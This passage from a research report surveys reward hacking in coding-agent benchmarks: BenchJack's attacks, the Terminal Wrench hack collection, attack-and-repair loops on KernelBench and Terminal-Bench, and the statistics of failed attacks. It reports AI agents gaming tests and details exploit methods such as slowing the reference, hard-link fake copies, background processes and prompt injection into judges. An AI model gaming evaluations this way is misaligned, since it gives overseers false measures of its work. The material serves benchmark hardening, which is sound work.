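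The rates from Cursor, Poolside and CAISI's SWE-bench records come from bug fixing and similar work, and they may not carry over to optimisation tasks. A bug report contains error messages and function names that an agent can search for, whereas a GSO task provides a slow script, which makes the right commit harder to find. But an optimisation may also be harder to work out than a bug fix, which makes looking it up more attractive. Prompts also affect the rates. Jain reports that hacking attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, and an open-ended optimisation score gives an agent a similar reason to continue.

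Designers could measure the rate directly by running the same agents on GSO with open and with restricted access. Comparing speedups would not be enough, because an agent that can no longer copy the expert's patch may find a different optimisation that is just as fast. Designers would also need to read the open-access trajectories to see how often agents searched for the patch, then check how many of those tasks the agents could solve with restricted access.

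## Deliberate attacks on benchmarks before release

Agents that are trying to do a task reveal only the shortcuts they happen to take, so some researchers tell an agent to cheat, and they then fix the weaknesses it finds in the benchmark. Ideally they do this before release, whereas detectors such as KernelGuard and HackDetector check submissions that agents have already made.

### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

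*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages. The agent first reads the benchmark's code to learn how scoring works and where a tested model's files or messages reach the scoring code. It then searches for eight classes of flaw and records which tasks each flaw affects. Finally, it writes an attack designed to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks, runs it through the official evaluation and revises it to hack as many tasks as possible.

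The attacker may study the scoring code, but the attack itself can use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run. The attacker also must not change the benchmark beforehand. A successful attack therefore confirms that a flaw is exploitable, which a list of suspicious lines of code cannot do.

Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from earlier incidents and turned them into a checklist of 30 questions for designers.

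| Flaw class | Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can change the environment in which the scoring code runs | Run the scoring code in a separate container or virtual machine |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Keep answers off the agent's file system and restrict internet access |
| Remote code execution | The scoring code executes text that the agent supplies | Treat that text as data and check it against a fixed format |
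| Prompt injection | A model judge may follow instructions hidden in the agent's answer | Mark off the agent's text and check verdicts against fixed rules |
| Weak string matching | An answer that lists many possibilities matches the right one | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips a check or counts an error as a pass | Submit an empty answer to every task and investigate any score above zero |
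| Trusting untrusted output | The scoring code accepts a log or result file that the agent could have written | Produce the result where the agent cannot write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or access it does not need | Grant only what each task requires |

None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited mainly tests speed, but most of the classes of flaw also apply to optimisation benchmarks. Isolation failures probably matter most, because an agent that can reach the harness can change the clock or slow down the baseline. Trusting the agent's output is just as serious if the harness accepts a runtime reported by the submitted program. Benchmarks built from public commits also have to keep the expert's patch away from the agent. Prompt injection and weak string matching matter less, because optimisation benchmarks usually use ordinary code to compare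 outputs.

None of the checklist's 30 questions covers the clock or repeated inputs, so a benchmark could satisfy them all and still reward the cached median. BenchJack's goal also leaves out some hacks, because it is to find high scores that require no work. An agent may instead do honest work and then use a shortcut to turn a 1.5× speedup into 3×.

### Repairs that failed under a second attack

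Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten widely used benchmarks of programming, web browsing, desktop use and similar work. It found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a task. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. A single flaw in a shared harness can let an agent cheat on every task, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is.

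A second coding agent then repaired each benchmark. The repairs blocked nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones that worked on the repaired versions.

| Benchmark | Tasks hacked before repair | Tasks hacked after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
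| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |

According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the scoring data came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. In FrontierSWE, the agent and the scoring code share a container in which the agent has administrator rights, so the agent could get around each added check. SkillsBench's repair deleted suspiciously small replacement programs, so the attacker made its replacements larger. In MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the repair moved the answers out of the agent's reach, but the agent could still recover them from public competition data.

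An optimisation harness has to run the submitted code to time it, so the two cannot be completely separate. The harness can still read the clock and compare the outputs in another process that the submission has no permission to change.

Wang and colleagues repaired the four benchmarks at the top of the table in three rounds. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. In the abstract, they report a fall from near 100%, which is right for three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at 33%. The first repair had worked best on these four, so the result does not show how well three rounds would work on other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues think the benchmarks with riskier designs need to be redesigned rather than patched further.

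The paper does not show that models use these attacks in ordinary runs. It also gives no cost for the audits, beyond a warning that large benchmarks can be expensive.

### The Terminal Wrench collection

BenchJack's attacker could read the scoring code, which most agents cannot do during an evaluation. Zhong and colleagues measured how many tasks an attacker can hack without that advantage. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents type commands in a terminal, and told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tests without doing the work. A language model judge separated the hacks from honest solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks marked as hacked and found no false alarms.

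The attackers hacked 323 tasks, or 16%. Zhong and colleagues published these tasks, together with 3,632 recorded hacks, as a collection called Terminal Wrench.

In one task, the agent had to repair a script that copies disk images. The agent replaced the copying with a link that gives the original file a second name. The test compared the contents under the two names, which matched because both names referred to the same file. A user who later edited the "copy" would also change the original. Creating the link takes almost no time, so an optimisation benchmark with the same test would record a very large speedup.

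Many of the tasks had several independent weaknesses, so blocking one hack left others open. This may be why a single attack before release is not enough. Zhong and colleagues report that the designers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had run an attacking agent once during their audit and asked people to read the results. The new attackers still hacked 13 of its 89 tasks.

### One KernelBench task through attack and repair

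Zhong and colleagues alternate three agents to find such weaknesses one after another. An attacker tries to get full marks without doing the task, and a fixer changes the harness to block each successful hack. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the repair only if the solver passes. The attacker tries again on the repaired harness, for up to ten rounds. If the attacker fails three times within a round, the system declares the task robust.

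In the main version, the attacker can read the harness and the fixers share repairs between tasks. Zhong and colleagues ran it on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, using the relatively weak Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer. The task they followed most closely was multiplying two square matrices.

**Attack.** The original harness ran the submission and the PyTorch reference in the same process. Submitted code could therefore slow down the reference.

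Fixers moved the two programs into separate processes. They also saved the original timing functions before loading the submission, made the harness wait for all GPU streams and made the random seeds unpredictable. All the repairs in the final harness for the matrix task came from 13 other tasks.

To save time, the system checked the repaired harness with KernelBench's reference solution instead of the solver agent, and the reference solution passed. But one repair, meant to stop submissions from inspecting the harness, had also disabled PyTorch's standard function for compiling kernels. Although the task's instructions recommend this function, the reference solution never uses it, so the check did not detect that the harness now rejected legitimate programs that did.

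The attacks continued on the faulty harness. In round 11, the fixer happened to test its changes with a program that used the missing function, and it narrowed the repair. In later rounds, the faulty version was copied back from other tasks. After the run, the researchers showed the fixer a legitimate program that the harness had rejected, and the fixer relaxed the two repairs that had caused the rejection.

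Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, two stronger models that had taken no part in the repair, tested its results. Gemini made 133 guided attacks, each based on one of 15 published KernelBench hacks. Each model also made 49 attacks without hints, and both submitted about 50 honest solutions.

| Harness for the matrix task | Guided attacks that succeeded (Gemini) | Unguided attacks that succeeded (Gemini / Opus) | Honest solutions accepted (Gemini / Opus) |
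|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% / 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Round 8 | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Round 11 | 0% | 0% / 0% | 94% / 22% |
| Final round | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 92% |

All four repaired versions look equally good if judged only by attack rates, but two of them reject every honest program. A designer who checks repairs against a single reference solution could publish one of those two.

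The zeros are limited evidence because an attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12×, so a false 5× counted as a failure. The researchers also rescored the same submissions on each version of the harness instead of running new attacks. This is reasonable for attackers that never see the harness or their results, but it does not test an attacker that adapts. The system's own attacker, which could read the harness, was still finding new hacks when the run ended.

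### Smaller gains on more varied tasks

Zhong and colleagues also hardened 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, this time with a solver agent. These tasks have less in common with one another than KernelBench's do, and the results were weaker. Unguided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 39% of attempts before the repairs and in 17% afterwards. The success rate of guided attacks, based on eight methods people had devised, fell only from 50% to 39%.

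The most successful of the eight leaves a program running in the background to interfere once the tests begin. It still worked in 73% of attempts, down from 87%. Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the same container the agent worked in, and BenchJack's repairs also failed to protect this kind of design. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a follow-up project that ran a similar loop with an isolated sandbox for the tests. The project lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

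The attacker's access to the tests made a large difference. When Zhong and colleagues removed this access but kept the shared repairs, guided attacks succeeded slightly more often after the repairs than before (56% compared with 52%). Without access, the attacker had not discovered the kind of methods used in guided attacks, so the fixer had no reason to block them.

### Attacks compared with human review

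Attacking agents and human reviewers tend to find different faults. An attacking agent looks for undeserved passes, so it has no reason to report a vague task description, a test that rejects correct work or a workload that no real user would run. Human reviewers can find all of these, but they may miss a weak check that an agent finds by trying exploits.

SWE-bench Pro gives a rough idea of how many tasks can still be hacked after careful human repair. Rajan reports that its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, then attacked 100 tasks from the new version with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had one attempt at each task without seeing the tests and one with the tests visible, and it hacked 23 of the 100.

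The 404 hours come to about 33 minutes per original task and would cost about $40,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their hardening runs and test attacks cost about $5,000 in model calls. The main KernelBench experiments also used eight NVIDIA H200 chips for about 48 hours. The two costs are not directly comparable, because the KernelBench tasks share one harness and the $5,000 excludes the researchers' own time. Still, attacks seem cheap enough to repeat whenever a stronger model comes out.

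Automated repair can make a benchmark reject more honest work. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. The test blocked programs that merely reported completion, but it also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula.

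Rajan found a cruder problem in a repair system for bug-fixing tasks. A language model wrote the new tests, and the reference solution failed 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result. Running the tests on the reference solution catches these errors with little effort. A new test can also accept the hack it was meant to block. In one run, a language model judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests, only one was. Designers therefore need to run each new test on the reference solution, the hack and several different honest solutions.

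People also write tests that are too strict, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. None of these studies had people and agents repair the same tasks, so they don't show whose tests reject honest work more often.

Some decisions still need a person. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the fixer can label an attack as a legitimate solution, and after three such labels in a row the system declares the task robust. A reviewer should check those cases, because if the fixer is wrong, the hack stays in place. The researchers also had to decide whether KernelBench submissions that gained speed by using less precise arithmetic were hacks. They considered these arguably legitimate and set the threshold at 12× instead of 10× so that they would not count as hacks.

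A person also has to decide whether a task is worth keeping. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to erase a file securely, but secure and ordinary deletion look the same afterwards inside the container. No change to the test can fix this, so the designers have to rebuild the environment or drop the task. In an optimisation benchmark, people have to judge whether the timed inputs resemble real use.

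### What a failed attack proves

If an attacker succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate. For large n the limit is about 3/n. After 49 failures it is about 6%.

The limit applies only to the attacker that made the attempts, under the same conditions. On a KernelBench task that averages blocks of numbers, none of the 49 attackers without access to the harness tried slowing down the reference. Zhong and colleagues' attackers, which could read the harness, used this hack twice. The weakness already existed, so the 49 failures were evidence only that attackers without access rarely found it.

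Zhong and colleagues' loop ends after three failed attacks, which is very weak evidence that a task is robust. Even if the attempts are independent, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the attacker's success rate. In the simplest version of the system, where the attacker could not read the harness and the fixers did not share repairs, the matrix task was declared robust after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then hacked it in 61% of unguided attempts, the same rate as before the repairs.

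Rajan shows how much the result depends on the attacker's strength and budget by comparing attacks on the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Attacker | Share of tasks hacked |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one run | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, at least one of three runs | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without part of the reference solution, average of three runs | 32% |

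These figures include every passing patch that behaves differently from the reference, though some may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on cases mentioned in the task description lowers the first two figures to 8% and 22%, but the stronger model still hacks far more tasks.

The variety of attacks matters as well as their number. All 133 guided attacks on the repaired matrix task failed, which would put an upper limit of about 2% on the success rate if the attacks were independent. But they used only 15 methods. If those were a random sample of all possible methods, the upper limit on the share that still work would be nearly 20%. Published hacks are not a random sample either, because designers can block them specifically.

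An attack on many tasks can also look more thorough than it is. Rajan had an agent attack 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing. The agent made one attempt per task and failed every time, but a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% on that task.

Rajan also tested the scoring programs without an attacker or a language model, by damaging correct outputs in known ways, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise and shuffling rows. Five of the 40 scoring programs accepted clearly wrong outputs, and four of those five came from tasks on which the attacking agent had failed. Repairs blocked the wrong outputs in four of the five cases. The fifth needed an expert to decide how far a scientific method may underestimate the true values.

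The same technique would have exposed the weak check in GSO's string replacement test, which still accepts the result when any entry after the fifth is changed. Designers could similarly test a timer by submitting programs whose speed they already know, such as the baseline with a fixed delay added.
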